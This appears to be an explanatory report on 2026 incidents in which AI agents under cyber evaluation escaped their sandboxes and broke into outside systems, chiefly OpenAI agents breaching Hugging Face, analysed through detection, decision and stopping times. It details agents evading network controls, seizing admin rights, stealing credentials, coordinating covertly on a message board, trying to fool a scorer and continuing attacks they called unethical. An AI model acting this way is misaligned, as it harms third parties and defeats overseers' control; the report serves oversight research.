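# Loss-of-control and cybersecurity obligations for AI agents, and whether oversight can stop an agent mid-action

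## AI agents, loss of control and the time available to stop one

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program reads that text, runs any command it contains and feeds the result back to the model, which then writes the next command. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) divides each turn of the loop into observing the state of a system, planning, calling a tool and recording the result. The loop runs until the model reports that it has finished or given up, or until it reaches the operator's limit on time or computation.

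The EU's AI Act does not define AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes them by five features. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside software, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. The fourth feature matters most for security because an agent can do damage directly, for example by deleting a file, whereas bad text has no effect until somebody acts on it.

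The best-documented breach by AI agents took place in July 2026. OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability got out of their closed test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, six days after the compromise of Hugging Face had ended, according to its technical report.

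According to the same report, each run, meaning one agent's work on one task from start to finish, had its own container, a walled-off portion of a computer with a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a tool for installing software. The container and the network controls around it formed the sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching other systems. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal server using a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves a right of access. Until early July, many supposedly separate runs shared both the server and the credential for it.

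### Why one task produces thousands of actions

An action is a step by which an agent affects a computer system, such as a command, a file write or a web request. Hugging Face's account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the July intrusion. They occurred between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days, counting only the actions the investigators could reconstruct.

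Numbers like this result from the agent's loop. An agent loses very little when a command fails, and it can use the error message in its next attempt, so an obstacle tends to lead to more actions rather than fewer. Impossible tasks are the extreme case. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved correctly. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, through which the separate runs had found one another. OpenAI also found that a model was more likely to probe its sandbox the longer it was allowed to work. Raftari concludes that an agent needs an acceptable way to end a hopeless task, such as reporting that it is blocked.

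OpenAI invited METR in as an outside evaluator. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that these experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives a formula for how such multiplication affects risk. Let F be the probability that one run has an effect outside its permitted scope before its budget runs out. If N runs are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − F)^N. If F is one in a thousand, the probability of at least one out-of-scope effect in a thousand runs is about 63%. Real runs are rarely independent, since they share a model, an environment and often the same difficult tasks. Bouke's bounds for dependent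 runs are therefore wide, from 0.1% to 100% in this example. The formula also doesn't account for runs that pass their discoveries to each other, as the July agents did.

### Loss of control without an attacker

Developers of general-purpose models can follow the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code describes loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Other definitions are much narrower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

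*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions, found that they agreed too little to be useful to policymakers, and proposed a new taxonomy. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises the taxonomy's three bands. "Deviation" covers harm that falls short of national consequences, "bounded" loss of control is severe and difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and the most severe.

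The July breach was not a loss of control by the Safety Report's standard, because OpenAI did shut the agents down. It looks like a deviation on Apollo's scale. The Code's wording fits better, though only in part, because OpenAI's staff could no longer reliably direct the agents but could still end a run once they knew they had to. Bouke reports that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI took the case as an early warning of loss of human control. That seems a fair reading, since the damage was limited but the same mechanism could recur with more at stake.

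Loss of control can happen without an AI system trying to defeat its operators. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scenarios that range from accidental to intentional and from one system to many. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also distinguishes accidental from adversarial cases, and its accidental cases include groups of agents that interact too fast for people to intervene.

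The Code of Practice lists "cyber offence" as a separate systemic risk, but mostly describes it as AI helping others, by enabling large-scale attacks or lowering the barriers for malicious actors. In the July intrusion, the agents were not helping a malicious actor. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents were involved, attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous agent system. OpenAI (2026), in its first public statement, described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, while the two companies thought they were after the solutions. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better score. Raftari argues that a system that can discover and combine capabilities can cause severe harm just by persistently pursuing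 such a narrow goal.

A breach of this kind therefore has two causes, which Bouke's model treats separately. The chance of an escape at each attempt is e = a × b, where a is the probability that the agent tries something outside its scope and b is the probability that the environment allows the attempt to succeed. If an agent oversteps in 2% of attempts and half of those succeed, e is 1%. Better training mostly lowers a, and better network security mostly lowers b; halving either halves the risk. In 20 of the 22 incidents that Bouke audited, the environment allowed an out-of-scope effect. He acknowledges that the separation is imperfect, because what an agent attempts depends partly on what the environment makes possible.

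### Before, during and after

People can oversee an agent at three times. An audit takes place before the agent acts. For example, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code of Practice requires a developer to evaluate a model, judge its risks acceptable and document the reasons before releasing it. Interruption means halting the agent during a live breach, the period in which it has unauthorised access and is still acting, before the harm is complete. Investigation and enforcement come after the harm, through incident reports, information requests and orders.

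The three can support one another. An audit can establish whether an off switch works, and an investigation can reveal why nobody used it, but neither halts a command that has already been sent. The Code of Practice lists "high velocity" among the characteristics of systemic risks, meaning that a risk may materialise quickly enough to outpace the measures against it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats real-time monitoring and the power to override as central to meaningful human oversight, and explains why both are hard to achieve with agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. It adds that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may be useless against an irreversible action.

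Four arrangements recur in discussions of how to watch an agent at work:

- With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the agent carries it out.
- With a human on the loop, the agent acts without approval while a person watches and can step in.
- A blocking monitor is an automatic check that examines an action beforehand and can refuse it.
- An after-the-fact monitor examines actions that have already happened, seconds or days later, and raises an alert.

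Products can combine a blocking monitor with a human in the loop. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks a risky call or asks the user. The July tests ran without this mode.

A monitor's ability to stop an agent matters more than how much it observes. In Bouke's model, a monitor lowers the chance of escape only if it can end the run, because the run may then end before the agent escapes. If a task is impossible within its permitted scope, the budget is unlimited, and the agent has a 1% chance of escaping and a 1% chance of stopping by itself at each attempt, it eventually escapes in half of such runs. If a monitor also has an 8% chance of ending the run at each attempt, the share falls to 1/(1 + 1 + 8), or 10%. If the same monitor only writes to a log that nobody reads in time, the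 share stays at 50%.

### The inequality

Security engineers have long treated defence as a matter of timing. *Time-based security explained* (Schwartau, 1998) gave the idea its standard form, P > D + R, which means that a protection must hold for longer than it takes to detect an attack and react to it. Schwartau later illustrated this with a jeweller's shop. If the window offers no protection, the alarm takes one second and the police take two minutes, the robbers have 121 seconds. In an article for Times Higher Education, he called this interval exposure time and used it to measure risk.

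For agents it helps to split the reaction in two, because deciding to stop a system and actually stopping it can fail separately. An interruption succeeds only if

D + T + S < H.

Detection time (D) runs from the agent's first unauthorised action until an alert reaches a person or program able to respond. Decision time (T) runs from the alert until the order to stop. Stopping time (S) runs from the order until the agent's actions actually stop. Time to harm (H) runs from the first unauthorised action until a particular harm is complete. Raftari proposes a similar measure, "intervention latency", which compares the shortest time to harm with the time taken to alert, decide and stop.

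An invented case illustrates the terms. At 12:00, an agent with an ordinary programming task enters a company server it has no right to use. A monitor raises an alert at 12:20. The engineer on duty reads the logs, telephones a manager and, at 12:50, gets permission to stop the agent. Its last process ends at 13:00. D is therefore 20 minutes, T is 30 and S is 10, for a total of 60. If nobody stopped it, the agent would do three kinds of damage, each with different timing. The last column shows what would change if the engineer could decide alone in five minutes.

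| Harm | H | Stop after 60 minutes | Stop after 35 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent copies a file of passwords | 10 minutes | Too late | Too late |
| Agent publishes customer records | 45 minutes | Too late | In time |
| Agent deletes the backups | 120 minutes | In time | In time |

An agent can therefore be stopped in time to prevent some of a breach's harms but not others. In July, according to OpenAI's timeline, configuration data first leaked from a Hugging Face server about eleven and a half hours before an agent first ran a command on one. A stop during that interval would have been too late to prevent the leak but in time to prevent the command. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that halting the source can prevent further damage without undoing earlier consequences.

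In the example, a faster telephone call would not save the passwords, because the alert comes ten minutes after the agent has copied them. A check before the action could. The agent has to wait while a blocking monitor or a human in the loop considers its request, so a slow decision delays the work without allowing the harm. With a human on the loop, the agent can keep doing harm while the person thinks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) relies on this difference to answer the objection that taking down a misbehaving coding agent may come too late. The proposed regime holds back the agent's code until it has passed review, so the outcome no longer depends on how fast a person reacts. The check must still recognise a harmful action in order to prevent it.

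For an after-the-fact monitor, T is often the easiest term to shorten. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* places a stage of understanding between detection and decision, but notes that intervention need not wait for a complete explanation and that automatic limits can act on a warning sign alone. Acting this early causes false alarms, each of which may halt legitimate work.

S is easy to underestimate. Suppose the agent in the example had put the copied passwords where a second run could find them. Stopping the first run at 13:00 would leave the backups exposed, because the second could still delete them at 14:00. The stop has to reach every run that can continue the activity. Containment has to follow, which means removing whatever would let the activity restart, such as stolen credentials and planted programs. The time to harm for the backups keeps running until the company changes those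 passwords.

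## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, step by step

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. In each task, the agent must attack one program, which runs in its own container, and extract a "flag", a string of data that proves the break-in. The instructions allow the agent to exploit only one specified flaw. OpenAI uses the test to estimate how dangerous a new model could be, so it turns off the filters that normally block this kind of work.

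According to METR, the benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, so those tasks can't be solved as instructed. That is well above the 22% of tasks that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests. Either the estimate is too high or models solved some of the tasks in some other way.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and never meant to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, with its safeguards reduced. The separate runs were connected through an internal package server, which ran JFrog's Artifactory. Agents fetched software from it and could also leave files on it. On 12 May at 17:06, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note there asking other agents to upload it. (All times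 are in UTC and come from OpenAI's technical report unless another source is named.) Other agents began to find such notes the next day, and the notes grew into the message board.

### Warnings in May and June

On 26 May at 18:24, agents first used the package server as a relay to computers outside OpenAI. By 20:04, other agents using a different route had written a file to Hugging Face with a token that a user had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected to the July intrusion. Around the same time, one of the company's internal teams saw an agent using the message board, as well as internet access that the rules didn't allow. OpenAI's report describes no response. This was 46 days before the agents obtained Hugging Face's secrets.

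Letting such behaviour continue did harm beyond the runs themselves, because some of these agents were in training. Training rewards whatever leads to a good score, so an agent that succeeds by an unauthorised route becomes more likely to take one again. OpenAI later reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to one another, had risen sharply. The agents that built a new message board in July came from a model trained while the old board was in use.

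At 20:15 on 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym made themselves administrators of the package server, and within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a scan for services that a machine can connect to. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the package server as a message board and a way into the internal network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

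Detection had therefore worked within 28 hours of the takeover, but the decision that followed was wrong. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce scans and break-ins, so an alert can look like a sign that the test is working. The responders also seem to have missed the administrator accounts, since OpenAI dates the discovery of an administrator-level compromise to July. But they knew that the agents had turned a server shared with other work into a route through the network, which was not part of any task.

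It is hard to say how much a stop on 27 June would have changed. It would have ended that run's access to the server, but it would not have removed the separate flaw, unknown at the time, that agents used to get out in July. Stopping the run would mainly have helped if OpenAI had then investigated why separate runs were communicating and kept the tests closed until it had an answer. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its account of those weeks has had limited outside scrutiny. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the alerts.

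### The shutdown of 5 July and the restart

The agents kept their access until their own traffic led staff to discover them. Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the package server and it went down. Staff restoring it noticed an unauthorised account and unfamiliar programs. At 19:50 on 5 July, staff opened a security incident, 8 days, 23 hours and 35 minutes after the takeover. Agents that generated less traffic might have kept their access for longer.

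This time OpenAI acted within hours. It took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July, 5 hours and 26 minutes after opening the incident. The rebuild erased the old messages. Responders also stopped giving new runs the shared credential and closed the path agents had used to become administrators. At 12:56 that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, so the repair worked against the methods the responders knew about.

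Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the people leading the response still did not know about the message board, although the staff who handled the June alert had identified it. Any notes those staff made either did not reach the people deciding on the repair or did not seem important to them. Many runs could still reach the new server and leave traces on it.

The earliest run in METR's records began at about 21:00 on 7 July, though others may have started sooner because the records cover only agents that later used the message board. At 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours after that run began, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt server. The repair had lasted 46 hours and 50 minutes, but the evaluations were paused for most of that time. The shutdown did stop the agents, but it failed to contain them because OpenAI restarted the same kind of test, with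 the same research model, before it understood what the agents had been doing.

### Three days with internet access

At 16:01 on 8 July, an agent posted the first message on a new board. Late that evening another agent, apparently unaware of the first board, started a second, which became the main one. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it. By the end of 13 July, the roughly 1,200 agents on it had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and most of the agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

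The agents had little to gain from the breach. METR found that they worked out very early how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the right answer to any task without breaking into anything. They held back from submitting calculated flags because they had read the research paper on the benchmark and inferred that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify flags obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have submitted a calculated flag and received full marks. Most of the effort on the board went into deceiving this nonexistent scorer, and the agents turned to Hugging Face largely for clues about how the scorer worked.

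On 9 July, the agents found a place to work from in an application that a customer had built on Modal, a cloud computing service. According to Modal's *a note on the hugging face agent incident*, the application was open to anyone on the internet and was designed to run code that strangers submitted. The agents did not compromise Modal's own platform. The two main accounts differ on the timing of this step. OpenAI puts the first code execution there at 08:30, whereas Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* uses Hugging Face's data to put the first command with full administrative rights at 04:01. Intervals calculated by combining the two companies' timelines could therefore be wrong by several hours.

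On 10 July at 09:41, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Each token gave write access to the platform. METR reports that for the rest of that day, agents tried to open accounts and asked for access to private datasets, and some looked for ways around problems such as being rejected as bots. The first leak from Hugging Face's servers came almost 19 hours after the agent found the tokens.

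OpenAI's chronology contains no alert from this period. On 9 July, after one agent had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox, OpenAI's network controls blocked the agent's attempt to reach the internet, but it then found a way around the block. A blocked attempt by an agent that has just broken out of its container is strong evidence of trouble, but it helps only if it prompts a person to investigate. The first leak came 76 hours and 32 minutes after internet access resumed. OpenAI has since claimed that its current monitors, which read agents' reasoning automatically, would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach.

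### Inside Hugging Face

The breach itself began on Saturday 11 July, when an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make one of Hugging Face's servers reveal its configuration. The table lists the events of the attack from that point. The entries for 19:53 and 22:43 come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's report by the IT firm noze.

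| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since first leak |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A production server returns its configuration, including secrets | 0 |
| 05:04 | Agents post working production credentials on the board | 26 min |
| 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a server | 11 h 29 min |
| 17:58 | Results have come back from several machines | 13 h 20 min |
| 19:53 | An agent takes full control of a host machine | 15 h 15 min |
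| 20:18 | Agents obtain a key to the company's private network | 15 h 40 min |
| 22:43 | A stolen credential gives administrator rights over several clusters | 18 h 5 min |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code | 44 h 12 min |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action | 57 h 36 min |

A cluster is a group of machines that software manages as one system, so an administrator of a cluster can control everything that runs on it. According to OpenAI's report, the agents went from running code on a single worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. By noze's times, they obtained the first administrator credential 6 hours and 36 minutes after the first command. OpenAI reports that they used that credential at around midnight and made the first changes to the clusters early on 12 July. The credential was so powerful because an old configuration mistake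 at Hugging Face had given a shared service far more rights than it needed.

Some of these steps happened too fast for almost any human to respond. Nobody is likely to notice a leaked password, understand the leak and revoke the password within 26 minutes on a Saturday morning. But an engineer would have had time to take the affected service offline in the eleven and a half hours before the first command. Revoking the leaked credentials alone might not have been enough, since the agents used a second flaw in the same service to run that command.

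The number of attackers also grew during those hours. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. About 20% were working on the Hugging Face attack when one of them confirmed the leak, and the share passed 90% later that day. Hundreds switched around noon. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the others on the board. Stopping the attack at 05:00 would have required halting about 100 of these agents, compared with more than 450 by late afternoon, all with access to the message board and the credentials on it.

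Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, contains 17,613 recovered actions. Noze gives the daily totals:

- 9 July: 3,779
- 10 July: 1,135
- 11 July: 7,677
- 12 July: 3,892
- 13 July: 1,130

The agents took 28% of their recorded actions in the first two days, before they entered Hugging Face's production systems. On 11 July they averaged one action every 11 seconds. These counts are minimums because Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from the agents' logs on one code sandbox, according to a passage of its report quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The total works out to 25 actions for each of the roughly 700 agents, which is implausibly few given that their transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

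The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and to CyberGym, a similar benchmark. Hugging Face found no changes to the models, datasets and software packages that its customers use. However, the agents gained the ability to change Hugging Face's source code, and on 13 July they opened a draft change to one private repository. The change never became part of any release.

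### What Hugging Face detected

Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems. It could not stop them from running, because they were on another company's computers and it did not know whose. In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face credited AI with finding the intrusion. Security tools in a large company produce far more signals than people can read, so Hugging Face uses language models to pick out the ones that matter. It said that correlating several of these signals revealed the compromise.

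The disclosure dates both detection and response only to "earlier this week". Since 16 July was a Thursday, that most naturally means Monday 13 July. If so, the agents had been taking data from production servers for at least 43 hours before anyone at Hugging Face recognised an intrusion. The company cut off their access that Monday. On this reading, detection took most of the 57 hours and 36 minutes, and deciding to stop the agents and stopping them took less than 15 hours in total.

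Hugging Face published the full technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to Noze's summary, several layers of monitoring produced signals during the attack, but the system did not raise their priority as it should have, and nobody put them together in time. Noze concludes that correlation was missing, which seems to contradict the earlier disclosure, though both can be true if the correlation happened late. SANS's *SEC536*, a page from a security training organisation, adds that the agents' early probing appeared as a series of doubtful signals, each too weak to trigger escalation. An alarm that evaluates each event separately will miss an attack made of thousands of small steps.

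The weekend made this worse. Hugging Face says it has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that this was not so before. If so, the delay had two causes. The system rated the signals too low, and even a high rating might not have reached anyone quickly on a Saturday. Better paging solves only the second problem, because the old ratings would not have triggered a page.

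Once the responders knew about the intrusion, they had to find out which credentials the agents had stolen so that they could be revoked. They tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The responders then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the credentials that the full analysis recovered, so a company that relied on the scan would have left most of the stolen credentials valid.

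### What ended the attack

Most of the agents had already stopped by the time Hugging Face shut them out. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the eleven most important coordinators of the attack, and all eleven had stopped by early that day. METR's investigators do not know why, but they think an outside process killed the runs, because the agents belonged to at least two batches with different starting times and METR saw no discussion among them of a shared limit about to run out. The investigators did not examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm this.

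OpenAI's chronology has no entry for 01:30. Staff seem unlikely to have stopped the runs out of concern about the attack, because OpenAI describes no alert until a week later and did not yet know that its agents were involved. A technical fault or a routine limit on the experiment would fit the facts better, but the published evidence does not establish why the runs stopped, so the event cannot be counted as a success of oversight.

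The mass stop reached most of the runs but missed some. Activity on the board then fell sharply, which METR attributes to the loss of so many agents and the lack of anything useful about the scorer in what they had stolen. The remaining agents continued for another 36 hours and 44 minutes, using credentials and tools that the others had left for them. They collected more passwords from servers in four cloud regions, downloaded a private 731 MB file and copied the source code. Hugging Face recovered 5,022 actions from 12 and 13 July, and all but the first hour and a half of that period came after the mass stop.

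On 13 July Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and cut the agents' network access. It also had to ask Modal, another company, to shut them out of the customer's application. Noze places the last recovered action, at 14:14, after the network cut. The agents still running noticed only that things had stopped working. One concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait, and another told the board that a token was no longer valid.

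Hugging Face had ended the breach of its own systems, but the activity inside OpenAI continued. At 08:46 that morning, about a week after the rebuild, agents had again made themselves administrators of OpenAI's package server. Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July could have prompted OpenAI to check its own agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the intruders had reached any of OpenAI's data.

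### The alert of 19 July

The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on Sunday 19 July at 12:03. The company's monitoring tool had detected unusual use of identities belonging to the package server. It had missed everything the agents did to Hugging Face, and nothing in the alert indicated that Hugging Face was involved. The alert came 11 days, 11 hours and 57 minutes after the agents regained internet access on 8 July.

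The agents active that day included some that ran on another unreleased OpenAI model. They had found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used it to become administrators once more without having to repeat the original break-in. With that access they moved into OpenAI's cloud systems while the responders investigated:

- At 14:43, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.
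- At 15:59, after 3 hours and 56 minutes, they had root access, meaning full control, on a host machine outside their container.
- At 16:48, after 4 hours and 45 minutes, an agent created a new administrator account on the package server.
- At 17:37, after 5 hours and 34 minutes, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs.

OpenAI does not record when somebody gave the order, so the last interval can't be divided into decision time and stopping time. The interval also ends when the shutdown began, not when it finished. Even so, OpenAI could have prevented the first of these harms after the alert arrived. If its responders had decided within 30 minutes, the limit OpenAI has since set for them, they would have had at least 2 hours and 10 minutes to shut down the runs before agents read the secrets. The responders had less reason to hurry than this suggests, because they did not know at noon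 what the agents would reach by three. But the alert concerned the package server, where OpenAI had discovered an administrator-level compromise only two weeks earlier.

At 17:34, three minutes before the stop began, an agent finally captured the flag for its task through a working attack on the program it had been given. OpenAI connected the runs to Hugging Face the next day, during the clean-up. It asked the company to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that, as Simon Willison notes in his timeline, Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

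## How other breaches by AI agents were discovered, and what ended them

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest from April, in which the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic hadn't known about any of them, and neither had the two victims it managed to reach.

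More cases from Google, Meta and the British government's testers became public over the next two months. The same questions apply to each: when the agent acted, who noticed, how long that took, and whether anyone interrupted it.

### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. On the first day of the review, Thursday 23 July, it found transcripts in which a model might have been online, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations without waiting to confirm an intrusion. By the next day it had identified all three incidents. On Monday 27 July it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company whose test environments the models had used. The halt could only prevent new breaches, because the ones in the transcripts were already over.

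The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises. As in ExploitGym, they had to retrieve a flag, but here the target was fictional. The instructions said that everything was simulated and that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag, so a model that couldn't find it on the intended target could attack real companies.

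The incidents went unnoticed because there was little monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the fact. Sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. The three incidents involved six runs, or one in every 23,501 that Anthropic reviewed. A random tenth of the transcripts would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

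Even the deliberate search was incomplete, because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of them. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

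### How the four incidents ended

The seven runs behind these incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching would have had time to step in, though how much time depended on when the run went wrong.

In one incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its proper target before it found the real company. It downloaded every user's email address within another 45 actions and deleted a user's account about 50 actions after that. If the actions were evenly spaced, the model finished the download between 13 and 44 minutes after it found the company, and deleted the account between half an hour and an hour and a half after finding it. The attack ended when the company's server stopped responding, for reasons Anthropic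 doesn't explain.

There was much more time to stop Claude Mythos 5. It reached the real internet at action 30 and soon decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Getting an account there took most of the run, and the package didn't appear until about action 1,395. Assuming again that the actions were evenly spaced, at least seven hours passed between the two events, during which an alert about the internet connection alone could have prevented the harm.

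PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour. This is the clearest case of an outside party interrupting part of an attack. But 15 systems had already installed the package, and one of them, a security company's scanner, had leaked credentials that the model used to enter that company's database. PyPI had no way to stop the run itself, and the model was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

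In the third incident, an automatic shutdown helped cause the breach. An unreleased research model was attacking its intended target when the test environment switched the target off, as scheduled, after 24 hours. The environment left the agent running, and it searched for the target, reached the public internet and broke into neighbouring systems. The agent stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

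The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the January incident tried to stop before it did any harm. It used a command to abort because it had accidentally made its target unreachable and could no longer complete the task. The command didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured the program that ran the test. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

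The attacks in these four incidents ended because of a time limit, a token limit, an unresponsive server and the model's own decision to stop. No one at Anthropic or Irregular stopped any of them.

A model's own decision to stop is hard to rely on. Anthropic replayed the research model's transcript many times from the point where it had recognised the real company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If the chance of stopping were an independent 5.5% in each stretch of ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach an even chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, some runs might continue indefinitely. But when the instructions offered a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

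Telling a model to stay within bounds was also unreliable. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, a reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when three turns of the model's own activity followed it. An operator who sends such a reminder can't assume, without further monitoring, that the agent has stopped for good.

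These cases provide little evidence about how well live monitoring works, because the runs had no monitor that could end them. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the transcripts. The blocking monitors it built after the incidents reliably catch the behaviour, which is encouraging but unsurprising, since the company designed them with these failures in mind. One of its after-the-fact monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

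### The same fault at Google and Meta

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May 2026, also during a test run by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, again, the fictional target shared its name with a real company and the model had internet access by mistake. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. According to *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Google vice-president said that the model stopped in all three cases when it identified the companies as real, though it already had access by then.

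Irregular says that all the relevant AI companies were notified in late July, so Google probably learned of the intrusions seven to thirteen weeks after they happened. The order of events suggests that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its transcripts, that Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and that the other companies heard at about that time. If so, Google found out because another company's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

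Meta announced its own case on 5 August. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes Meta as blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave a Meta model internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service, according to Meta's statement in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Meta later stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox or carried out a sophisticated attack.

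Anthropic's four incidents, Google's three and Meta's one all involved the same testing company, Irregular, and seemingly the same underlying fault, so they should not be counted as separate evidence that companies are slow to notice breaches. Irregular told Sabin that the Gemini incident involved the same security issues as the incidents at other companies. A source also told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each side expected internet access to work. When expectations are unclear, each side can easily assume that the other is checking the connection.

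### Cases with other causes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a different kind of failure on 4 August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cyber test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. The case involved an open-source software project. Anthropic later built a simulation based partly on this incident, which tested, among other things, whether a model would try to deceive code reviewers. Nothing like that happened in Anthropic's own four incidents, so this part of the simulation probably comes from the British case.

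Sealing the sandbox off from the internet would have prevented the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta, but that isn't an option when the test requires internet access. Somebody then has to distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones while the agent is working. For tests of unreleased models that need internet access, Anthropic now says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

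OpenAI had a further incident in May 2026, involving RubyGems, the public registry for software packages in the Ruby language.

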